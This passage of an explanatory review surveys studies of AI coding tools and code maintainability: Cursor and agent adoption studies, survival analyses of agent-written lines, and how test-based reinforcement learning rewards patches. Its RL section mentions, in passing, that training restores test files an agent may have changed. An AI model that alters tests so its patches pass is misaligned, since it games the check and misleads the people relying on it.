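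A separate analysis suggested that the final CodeHealth score was slightly higher, by about 0.10 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), when the first developer habitually used AI. The first developer's Java skill had a slightly larger estimated effect, at 0.16 points.

The random assignment decided only whose code each person received in the second phase. In the first phase, the researchers assigned participants to the AI group if they already preferred working with AI, and this group included more Java beginners. The study therefore compares code from two somewhat different groups of developers, though the researchers adjusted for Java skill and AI experience in part of their analysis.

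The researchers excluded any first-phase solution that failed its acceptance tests, so people only extended code that had passed, as in the SWE-Maintain pairs without inherited failures. The experiment can therefore test for code debt and perhaps for untested mistakes, but it can't measure the extra work of taking over broken code.

The experiment also has limited relevance to today's agents. Participants did the work in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers typically read and corrected the suggestions before submitting them. The application had only about 2,500 lines, and participants extended it in a single round. Borg and colleagues warn that AI could still make systems harder to maintain by increasing the amount of code, even if each file is easy to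 read. They cite field data in which complexity rose after open-source projects adopted Cursor.

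## Open-source projects before and after adopting coding agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and experiments with small programs. Field studies instead follow real projects for months after they start using AI tools. In the largest of these studies, open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor had about 30% more static-analysis warnings and 42% more complexity than expected. Much of that rise probably comes from the projects having more code, and one of the study's own checks found no clear rise. Later studies also found added complexity, but they don't establish whether it slows projects down.

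### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a project with its own past can be misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that four projects made 151 commits in the six months before they adopted the agent OpenHands and 752 in the months after. It cautions against attributing this fivefold increase to the agent. A team might adopt an agent just as it starts a big new feature, when it would have made more commits anyway.

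Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by adding a control group of similar projects that did not adopt the tool. Suppose the average project in each group has these numbers of warnings:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| Controls | 150 | 170 | +20 |

The controls gained 20 warnings without the tool, so the method assumes the adopters would have gained 20 as well and reached 220. The adopters actually reached 260, so the estimated effect is 40 warnings, or about 18% more than expected. The method doesn't require the groups to start at the same level.

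This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, adopters and non-adopters would have changed by the same amount on average. If adopters gained 60 warnings but would have gained 50 anyway because they were growing faster, the true effect is 10. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the tool, but they can check whether the two groups changed at similar rates before adoption. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out that projects changed their plans in the same month they adopted the tool.

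Projects adopt tools at different times, so the main studies fit a model to all the months without the tool, including adopters' months before adoption. They then use the model to predict what each adopter's later months would have looked like without the tool. The estimated effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted values.

### The Cursor study

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, searched GitHub for the configuration files that tell Cursor how to work in a project, and dated each project's adoption of Cursor to when its first such file appeared. They found 806 projects with at least 10 stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

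For each adopter, the researchers looked for three projects in the same programming language with a similar age, level of activity and recent growth. This gave 1,380 distinct controls, some of which matched more than one adopter. The match was imperfect, as the Cursor projects were younger than the controls and averaged about four times as many pull requests before adoption. A few huge projects raised the averages, so the typical difference was smaller.

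The average changes after adoption, compared with the prediction, were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +42% |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months tracked. The count of added lines also doesn't show whether those lines stayed in the code.

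Most of the new warnings concerned maintainability rather than bugs. In a sample without a control group, the average project gained 21 more naming warnings per month after adoption than before, and 16 more about leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code. Warnings about logic errors and security each rose by about two per month. Warnings about outdated interfaces were among the kinds that fell, perhaps because the models suggested newer interfaces.

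The rise in warnings and complexity depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried three:

| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method (Borusyak and colleagues) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Two-way fixed effects | +83% | +18% | +26% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +54% | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

The second method is older and can be biased when projects adopt at different times. The third avoids that bias by estimating the effect separately for each month's group of adopters. He and colleagues suggest that these groups were too small to reveal a real effect, but small groups should mainly make the estimate less precise. The rough 95% range for complexity under this method is −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%. The third method also adjusts only for each project's characteristics before adoption, while the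 other two adjust for its current size and activity. The researchers can't say which approach is right and advise caution about their quality findings. The early burst of code appears under all three methods.

### More code or worse code

A project that doubles in size will usually have about twice as many branches and warnings, even if the new code is as clean as the old. He et al. list lines of code among the variables they adjust for, which should remove much of this effect, yet they attribute a large part of the rise to bigger codebases.

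Their evidence is a second model that follows each project from month to month. In this model, a codebase with 10% more lines has about 8.5% more complexity. Once the model accounts for size and recent activity, Cursor adds about 9% to complexity (95% range roughly 3% to 16%) and has no detectable effect on warnings. On this evidence, the problem is much smaller than the 42% suggests, though a team still has to maintain all the extra code.

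Dividing by the number of lines can mislead in the opposite direction. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic tools with 77 controls. It counted architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other. Averaged over the months after adoption, smells per thousand lines were 6.7% lower than predicted. The total number of smells was almost the same as predicted (+1.1%, 95% range −8% to +11%), but the amount of code was 12.8% higher. If a project with 100 smells grows from 20,000 to 25,000 lines and still has 100, the rate drops from 5 to 4 per thousand lines even though nobody has fixed any smells.

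A flat total is mildly good news, because the new code apparently brought few new structural problems. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI tools may write more complex code inside each module while respecting the boundaries between modules. They also conclude that quality per line got worse in the Cursor study, because warnings rose 30% and added lines rose 29%. This comparison is invalid because the 29% is the increase in how fast adopters added lines, not the growth of their codebases.

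The same problem affects shares of commits. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 608 projects that had saved their developers' AI chats. After the first chat, the average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, but the average number of these commits fell from 17.3 to 16.1 per project. The researchers attribute the higher share to a drop in other activity and find no broad decline in quality. The study had no control group, and the median project had only one active contributor.

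### Whether complexity slowed the projects down

He and colleagues argue that technical debt helps explain why the early burst faded. They used their month-by-month model to test whether higher complexity or more warnings in one month led to fewer added lines in the next, holding size, recent output and Cursor use constant. A busy month can itself raise complexity, so they used values from two and three months earlier to help separate cause from effect. This works only if those earlier values are unrelated to whatever else drives current output. The model passed the usual statistical checks, but those checks can't prove that assumption.

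According to the paper's text, doubling complexity cuts the next month's added lines by 64.5%, and doubling the warnings cuts them by 50.3%. The coefficients in its results table imply smaller drops, of about 39% and 33%.

Even if the model is right, technical debt probably explains only part of the slowdown. A 42% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22% under the same coefficients. Complexity would have to reach about four times its original level to cancel the 184% boost attributed to Cursor itself, and He and colleagues consider such a rise unlikely.

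The researchers also think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, projects kept adding more code than expected. That fits the explanation, but developers may also be more likely to edit the configuration in busy months.

### Autonomous agents, with and without earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It counted a project as an adopter from its first agent pull request and required at least ten in total, which is better evidence of real use than a configuration file.

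The study, published in January 2026, separates projects that showed no sign of earlier AI tools from projects that had already used an AI code editor:

| | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 401 | 117 |
| Controls | 606 | 73 |
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
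| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the first group, added lines stayed at least 49% above the prediction throughout the following six months. In the second group, output rose briefly and then fell, and by the sixth month added lines were about 61% below the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the projects in the second group had already gained most of the benefit they could get from AI. Those projects were also more popular and received more pull requests, so reviewing agents' work may have been a bigger bottleneck.

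Complexity rose by similar amounts in both groups, but only the Cursor projects slowed down, which makes it less likely that complexity was the main reason. The other group's output might have risen even more with simpler code, but any slowing effect from complexity was too weak to cancel its gain within six months.

The complexity figure for the second group is doubtful. Complexity in these projects was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused all of the difference. The researchers acknowledge this problem. With only 73 controls, a few unusual projects could also have affected the result.

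### Projects with written instructions for AI

Many teams now keep instructions for AI tools in the project itself, in files with names like `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. A typical rule might tell the agent to use named constants instead of unexplained numbers. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the projects in the January study and checked which had committed such files by November 2025. For projects without earlier AI tools, the changes after adopting an agent were:

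| Measure | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions, even though those projects added more code. The evidence doesn't establish that the instructions caused the difference.

The two complexity estimates are imprecise, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the gap between them could easily be due to chance. Both estimates for added lines are below the 77% that Agarwal and colleagues reported for almost the same projects, so splitting the sample seems to have changed the results in other ways.

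Among the projects with instructions in this group, only 3.8% had committed their first instruction file before the month they adopted the agent. The rest did so that month or later, so the agents may have had no instructions to follow for some of the period. Some teams may also have written instructions because their code was already getting worse. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that this would make the instructions look less useful than they are.

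Teams that write instructions probably differ in other ways. They may review and test more carefully, or pay for better models. Even within a project, developers differ in how strictly they check agents' work. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that occasional contributors were more likely than core developers to merge agents' changes without running automated checks. Adjusting statistically for a project's fixed characteristics can't fully remove the effect of such differences if they start to matter only after the project adopts an agent.

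The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating and don't claim that the files caused the difference. SlopCodeBench provides some independent evidence that instructions help, since prompts asking for cleaner code lowered complexity there. But the field study records only whether a file exists, not how good its rules are. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never changed 73.8% of these files after first committing them, so many were probably out of date. Writing a short set of rules takes little effort and is worth trying, but nobody has shown that it halves the growth in complexity.

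### What counts as adoption

A Cursor configuration file shows that at least one person tried the tool, but not how many colleagues used it, for how long, or whether they accepted its suggestions. If many adopters hardly used Cursor, the average effect will be smaller than the effect of regular use. In line with this, He and colleagues found larger rises in warnings and complexity in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had also made at least 80% of the commits.

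The control projects may also have used AI. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT often leave no trace in a project, and a developer can use Cursor without committing a configuration file. Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI tools in 8 of their 90 original controls. These studies therefore can't estimate the effect of using AI compared with using none. They compare visible adoption of a particular tool with developers' existing practices, which often included some AI.

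The two studies' data end in August and November 2025, before any of the current models came out. Cursor introduced its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, so some of the earliest adopters began with a version that could edit several files but couldn't work as an agent. Most of the projects in the January study adopted their first agent between April and July 2025. Newer models may write simpler code, but teams may also let them write much more of it with less supervision.

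The studies track projects for only about six months after adoption. That is enough time to see complexity build up, but the full effect of technical debt may appear only when someone has to make a major change years later.

### How developers' habits changed

Developers who rely on agents to do the careful work might test less and put less effort into their own code. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for such changes in 669 developers from 103 projects that had adopted agents. The control group was 228 developers from projects without visible agent activity.

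She found no loss of effort. The amount of coding stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, the only large change that she links to agents. Agents can write both tests and descriptions, so some of these improvements may reflect the agents' behavior more than the developers'.

Tests and complexity can rise together, since a developer can add tests for a feature and still merge a complicated implementation of it. The extra tests may matter more for maintenance than the added complexity, because agents in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread had more trouble with broken or missing behaviour than with untidy code. But the number of tests doesn't show whether they would catch the mistakes that later cause problems.

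The evidence on code review is mixed. Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the projects without agents, so she attributes the change to wider trends. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers and reached a different conclusion. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell.

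The two studies use different comparisons, so both could be right about what they measured. Reviewers may have become more lenient in general, while people who often see agents' work may have become more lenient towards it in particular. The second study interprets the change as habituation under a growing workload. It rules out smaller pull requests as the explanation, since their typical size did not change. But reviewers might also approve more because the agents' code improved, or because their colleagues learned to give agents more suitable tasks.

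Companies may get better results than open-source projects because they can require reviews and tests. In a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations, reported by LeadDev, Cursor's agent greatly increased output without worsening the rate of fixes. Fix rates mostly reflect faults that someone has noticed, so this result is weak evidence about complexity.

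### How teams try to keep the code clean

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey of 203 developers, 57% of whom said they paid more attention to unnecessary size or complexity when a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, but only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks to verify agents' work.

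One response is to have agents do the upkeep too. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal product with Codex, the company's coding agent, and allowed nobody to write code by hand. The team started with an empty project in August 2025, and five months later the project had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. The report comes from the company that sells Codex and includes no independent measurements.

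Codex copied patterns that were already in the code, including bad ones, so they spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up as the amount of code grew, so they automated the work:

1. The engineers wrote down rules for the code. For example, Codex should use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and should check the format of incoming data instead of guessing it.
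2. Codex runs regularly in the background and looks for code that breaks the rules.
3. It updates a quality grade for each part of the product and opens small refactoring pull requests.
4. People can review most of these in under a minute, and the system then merges them automatically.

The team also uses automatic checks to enforce some rules before merging a change. The code is divided into layers, and a check fails if a lower layer depends on a higher one. The error message includes instructions for Codex to fix the problem. Another recurring run checks for documentation that no longer matches the code. The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, but the file went out of date and left less of the agents' context for the task. It now uses a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents.

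This is regular perfective maintenance, and it shows that agents can do such work when people define and schedule it. How well it works is harder to judge, because Lopopolo gives no figures for complexity, bugs or the time later changes took, and no comparison with a similar project that skipped the clean-ups. The team itself estimated that it built the product in about a tenth of the usual time.

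The clean-up runs check for departures from written rules, so they are best suited to problems such as duplicated helpers and could easily miss a function that follows every rule but returns the wrong answer. The team has few checks that can block a merge, because it would rather correct mistakes later than delay work. That may be reasonable for an internal product whose users can report problems quickly, but it would be riskier for a library that thousands of other programs depend on. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

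## How long agent-written code lasts after it is merged

Some studies follow individual lines of code after the merge and record when and why someone changes them. This separates the agents' code from other code added in the same months, which studies of whole projects can't do when they find extra warnings. The line-level studies disagree about whether agent code lasts longer than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that researchers' methods can produce much of this disagreement. In its data, code from GitHub Copilot lasts longer than human code in the same projects, but the evidence on Devin is too limited to draw a conclusion. Other studies suggest that agent code needs somewhat more bug fixes, but that finding is less certain.

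### Survival analysis with five lines of code

The method comes from medicine, where it estimates how long patients live after a treatment. For code, it estimates how long a line lasts after a project merges it, until a later commit changes or deletes it. In the calendar library, the line containing `first <= e.date < last` would last until someone replaced the `<` with `<=`. Most studies count a line as changed even if someone only renames a variable or adjusts the spacing.

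Many lines are still unchanged when the data end, and the researchers know only that such a line lasted at least that long. Dropping these lines would make code look too short-lived, and treating them as permanent would make it look too durable. A Kaplan-Meier curve avoids both errors by using each line for as long as the researchers could observe it. The estimated share of lines that last beyond time *t* is

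S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one factor for each day up to *t* on which any line changes. Here *d* is the number of lines that change that day, and *n* is the number still unchanged and under observation just before.

Take five invented lines. A project merged line 3 later than the others, so the researchers could follow it for only 60 days:

| Days since merge | Event | Lines under observation just before | Estimated share that lasts longer |
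|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Line 1 changes | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 40 | Line 2 changes | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 60 | Data on line 3 end | 3 | 0.60 |
| 90 | Line 4 changes | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 150 | Data on line 5 end | 1 | 0.30 |

Plotted over time, the last column steps down at each change. The final share would have been 0.25 if line 3 had been left out, and 0.40 if line 3 had been assumed never to change.

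To compare two groups, researchers usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line changes now, given that it has lasted this long. If 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines changes on a given day and the hazard ratio for agent code is 0.8, then 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines change that day. Agent code lasts longer than human code if the ratio is below 1 and changes sooner if it is above 1. If the five lines above were human code and agent code had a constant ratio of 0.5, about 55% of agent lines would last beyond day 90, compared with 30% of human lines, since 0.30 to the power of 0.5 is about 0.55.

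### Conflicting results

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 112,000 pull requests by people and five agents from June to August 2025. They checked whether the lines added in merged pull requests remained after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines slightly more often than any agent's.

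This comparison pools very different projects. About 75% of the Codex pull requests were in projects with no stars on GitHub, compared with 40.5% of the human ones. New personal projects may change quickly no matter who writes the code.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects with sustained agent use from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared agent and human lines only within the same project. It found no clear difference in how soon lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw counts, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged at the end, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were newer on average and had had less time to change.

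The reasons for changing agent and human lines differed. Agent lines were changed to fix bugs at a 49% higher rate than human lines (interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of about one line in every 75.

*Who Finishes the Job?* compared whole pull requests and found a similar gap between agents and humans. It searched for later pull requests that edited the same file within 30 days and fixed the original change. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the candidates, after testing the model against human annotators. Such a fix followed 3.7% of merged agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison doesn't adjust for size, and a larger pull request has more places for a bug. In Popescu and colleagues' sample,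 the median pull request changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for humans, although Codex's pull requests were no larger than human ones.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* suggests the opposite. It compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agent-created files and 16.8% of later commits to the human-created files. In the first month, the agent-created files also received about half as many commits as the human-created ones.

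Projects vary so much that an average may not describe any one of them well. Xia and Miller found that agent lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This result covers all changes, not just repairs, and the six project characteristics in the model together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. In their results table, projects where tests made up more of the changed files also had higher ratios, though not significantly so. This seems to contradict their statement that weaker testing was associated with higher ratios.

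### The same code analysed in 88 ways

In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that agent lines lasted longer than human lines in the same projects when each pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was no longer significant when each line counted equally. They therefore went back to the same data, 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects, and tested how much the result depends on choices like this weighting. The projects had merged all of this code before August 2025, and the study followed it until the end of that year.

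The researchers split the agents into two groups. One contains Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which work under varying degrees of human supervision. The other contains Devin, which developers give whole tasks. The researchers ran 44 analyses per group, 88 in total, using different combinations of ways to track lines, choose files, weight large pull requests and define a change. Some analyses compared agent code with human code across all projects, and others compared them only within the same project.

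They then calculated the margins of error in more than one way. The table shows how many analyses found that agent code lasted significantly longer, did not differ, or changed significantly sooner:

| Agent code | Human code from | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Errors clustered by project: longer / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | All projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
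| Supervised agents | The same projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | All projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | The same projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

For the supervised agents, the hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, indicating that agent code lasted longer than human code, although only 24 of the differences were significant with clustered errors. To see how many significant results chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the "agent" and "human" labels among the pull requests 500 times. The shuffled data rarely produced as many significant results in which agent code lasted longer as the real data did.

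Copilot accounts for most of this result. At any given moment, its lines were about 35% less likely to change than human lines in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all include 1. The Claude Code estimate is based on only 31 pull requests, too few to show much about how long its code lasts.

### Why clustering changes the verdict on Devin

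Fifteen of the 22 comparisons across projects show Devin's code changing sooner than human code when lines are treated as independent, but only three do when errors are clustered by project. The two methods give the same hazard ratios and differ only in their margins of error.

Treating lines as independent can overstate the evidence, because one decision can affect many lines. Suppose one team deletes an old module containing 500 lines by Devin, while another leaves an equally large module of Devin's code alone for years. The data then include 1,000 lines but only two decisions, which is very little evidence about how long Devin's code usually lasts.

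Clustered standard errors account for correlation between lines in the same module. Suppose each of a module's 500 lines shifts the estimate by one unit in the same direction. Treating the lines as independent means squaring each shift and then adding the results, which gives 500. Clustering means adding the shifts first and then squaring the total, which gives 250,000. The module's contribution to the standard error is the square root of these numbers, so clustering makes it about 22 times as large. If the lines shift the estimate in different directions, they partly cancel out and the increase is smaller.

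When every line counted equally across all projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. The confidence interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent, but it widened to 0.43 to 1.89 after accounting for clustering. The standard error grew from 0.008 to 0.38, so the roughly 466,000 Devin and human lines in this comparison carry about as much information as 200 independent lines.

Shuffling the labels often produced at least three "sooner" verdicts out of 22, so the three observed are not unusual. Even the 15 verdicts from the independent calculation were not very unusual, since about 9% of the shuffles gave at least that many.

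The comparison within projects found no difference between Devin's code and human code, but only 31 projects contained both. Rahman and colleagues calculate that, with so few projects, they could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. The comparison would probably miss a difference if Devin's code changed twice as fast as human code.

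The estimates themselves also move, mainly because of one pull request. Devin added 36,537 lines to the project pdfme in a single request, or 41.7% of all its lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of them had changed by the end. The weight of that request decides on which side of 1 the ratio falls:

| What counts once, across all projects | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% interval, clustered |
|---|---|---|
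| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each line, without the pdfme request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

All of these ways of counting are valid. Counting lines is suited to estimating what share of Devin's lines will need attention, but counting pull requests is more useful for deciding whether to accept the next one.

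### Re-running the earlier studies

Rahman and colleagues also applied versions of the published designs to their own data. With Popescu and colleagues' design, Devin's and Claude Code's lines lasted less well than human lines over three weeks, as in the original study, but Codex's and Copilot's lasted better. When they compared agent and human lines within the same project, only Copilot's still differed from human lines, and they lasted longer.

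The length of the study may also explain part of the conflict. After 30 days, 90.4% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 88.8% of lines from the supervised agents and 88.2% of Devin's. The order reversed after about 45 to 60 days, and by the end 25.0% of human lines had changed, compared with 20.1% for the supervised agents and 21.5% for Devin. A study that stops after three weeks could therefore favour human code even if a longer one would favour agent code. However, the early gap is small and uncertain.

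Xia and Miller's design again showed no clear overall difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. The result for corrective changes depended on the method used to classify commits. The ratio was 0.68 when most labels came from simple keyword rules and 1.37 when most came from language models, but neither was statistically significant. Keyword rules make obvious mistakes. In one project, they counted a commit whose message began with "fix:" as a bug fix, although it only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic check.

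The original finding may still hold. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with hand labels on a sample of 100 commits, much better than the keyword rules did here, and the 1.37 from the language models is close to their 1.49. Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the commits that change code are bug fixes, whether agents or people wrote the code. But this is a share of commits, while Xia and Miller measured how often lines needed a fix. It seems plausible that agent code needs modestly more bug fixes, though none of the studies can rule out that agents received more error-prone tasks.

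### A checklist for later studies

Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations, each tied to how far the choice moved their results. Besides clustering by project and reporting more than one way of counting, the main ones are:

- **Follow the line, not its number.** If someone adds an import at the top of the calendar file, every line below it moves down by one. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes reported by a tracker based on line numbers were real, compared with 99% for a tracker that followed the lines themselves.
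- **Leave out generated files and copied third-party code.** Projects replace such files all at once. Keeping them raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one bundled file.
- **Compare code within the same project.** Agents and people often work in different projects. Only 10 of the 215 projects contained code from both Devin and the supervised agents.
- **Say which code the observation period excludes.** Requiring eight months of data removed 62% of Devin's lines, including the pdfme request, and moved its ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. The longer period itself made almost no difference.
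- **Check the labels for why code changed.** Researchers should compare any automatic classifier with a sample that people have labelled.

They also recommend publishing the results of every reasonable combination of choices. This would make it harder to mistake one favourable analysis for a general result, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of projects that contain both kinds of code.

### Who does the later work

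The findings also seem to conflict on whether people or agents maintain agent-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that people made 83% of later commits to files that agents created. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that made the original change supplied 69.6% of the verified fixes, and people supplied 27.4%.

Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent code. That figure covers every later commit over at least six months, including new features. Agents did more of the early work on Devin's code. Devin itself made 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests within 30 days, and no other agent made any. This second figure covers only repairs, so the two describe different work.

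The figures for people are probably somewhat too high. Rahman and colleagues identified who made a change mainly from the GitHub account, but Codex normally works through a developer's own account, so much of its later work would count as human. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, which uses a dataset that can also identify Codex by its branch names, Codex made about 74 of the 183 fixes that agents made to their own work. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits naming an agent as co-author as agent work, the human share fell to 83.7%, but this method still misses agents that aren't named.

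Xia and Miller, who did count co-author notes, report that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. They chose projects that used agents regularly, and their study ran until May 2026, five months longer than Rahman and colleagues'. Agents may now do a larger share of this work than the earlier data suggest. People still made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and developers can also spend time requesting and checking agents' commits.

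### What survival measures

A line can last for reasons other than its quality. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* suggests that developers may avoid agents' files because they find them hard to understand, or that the program may hardly use those files. None of these studies records whether a line ever runs.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, lines in new files and in test files lasted longer, and the supervised agents wrote more of both. Adjusting for this difference reduced the agents' advantage only slightly, so it can't be the main explanation. But the researchers couldn't adjust for the task itself, and developers may give agents simple, self-contained jobs that rarely need revisiting.

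Faulty code can last a long time too. The `day == 31` patch would stay in place until someone noticed the events it still misses. Copying code, which was common in SlopCodeBench, also makes the old lines look durable because it leaves them untouched. A developer who later merges three copies into one function deletes dozens of lines, so the survival curve drops even though the code has improved.

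Early changes can also be a normal part of the work. Devin's changes to its own lines came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and 14 of 20 sampled changes continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Copilot's came a median of 42 days after the merge, and 14 of 20 were separate, later maintenance. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely projects use agents, adds that when code takes little effort to produce, developers can build several versions of a solution before choosing one. The discarded versions are short-lived but may still have been useful.

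Bug fixes are therefore more informative than changes in general, though they are harder for researchers to identify. They also don't reveal bugs that nobody has found, or show whether a fix took five minutes or a week.

These studies also cover only merged code. Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so the merged code comes from the better code that agents wrote. Rahman and colleagues' sample ends with code merged in July 2025, so it doesn't directly measure how long code from current models lasts.

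A team can learn more from its own history if it has enough code to compare. In the project weave, 17% of 332 lines written by supervised agents changed during the study, compared with 93% of 296 human lines. In mini-qr, 73% of the agent lines changed, compared with 1% of the human lines, but there were only 30 agent lines, so a single commit could have produced that result.

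## What reinforcement learning on tests rewards

Developers usually train coding agents with the same kind of tests that SWE-bench uses to score them. A reward based on these tests discourages agents from breaking existing behaviour that the tests cover. But a clean patch and a bloated one earn the same reward if both pass, and the reward is given before anyone has to change the code again. Some developers have added rewards for code quality, and in two controlled experiments graders rated the resulting code higher. No published experiment seems to show that the choice of reward makes agents bad at maintenance.

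### From four patches to one update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For a coding agent, one step usually goes like this:

1. The training program gives the agent an issue and a project that lacks the fix.
2. The agent makes several independent attempts, often 8 or 16, and each one ends in a patch.
3. The program tests each patch as SWE-bench does, after restoring any test files the agent may have changed.
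4. A patch earns 1 if it passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and 0 otherwise.
5. The program compares the rewards within the group. It then adjusts the model so that the above-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.

*Li²SAO* (2026) uses this all-or-nothing reward. Together AI also used it in 2025 when it helped train an agent, DeepSWE-Preview, with reinforcement learning alone. This training raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% in 200 steps.

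The comparison in step 5 gives each attempt a number called its advantage. In a common method, GRPO, the formula is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose an agent writes four patches for the missing event in the calendar library. Two pass, but one of them adds 60 lines of unnecessary helper functions. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both passing patches get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives +0.87.) The last two columns show what happens if the clean patch earns an extra 0.1 for quality:

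| Patch | Reward | Advantage | Reward with quality term | Advantage with quality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Bloated fix | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Fix that doesn't work | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fix that breaks an old feature | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the quality term, training still makes the bloated patch more likely, but it pushes the model about a fifth harder towards the clean one.

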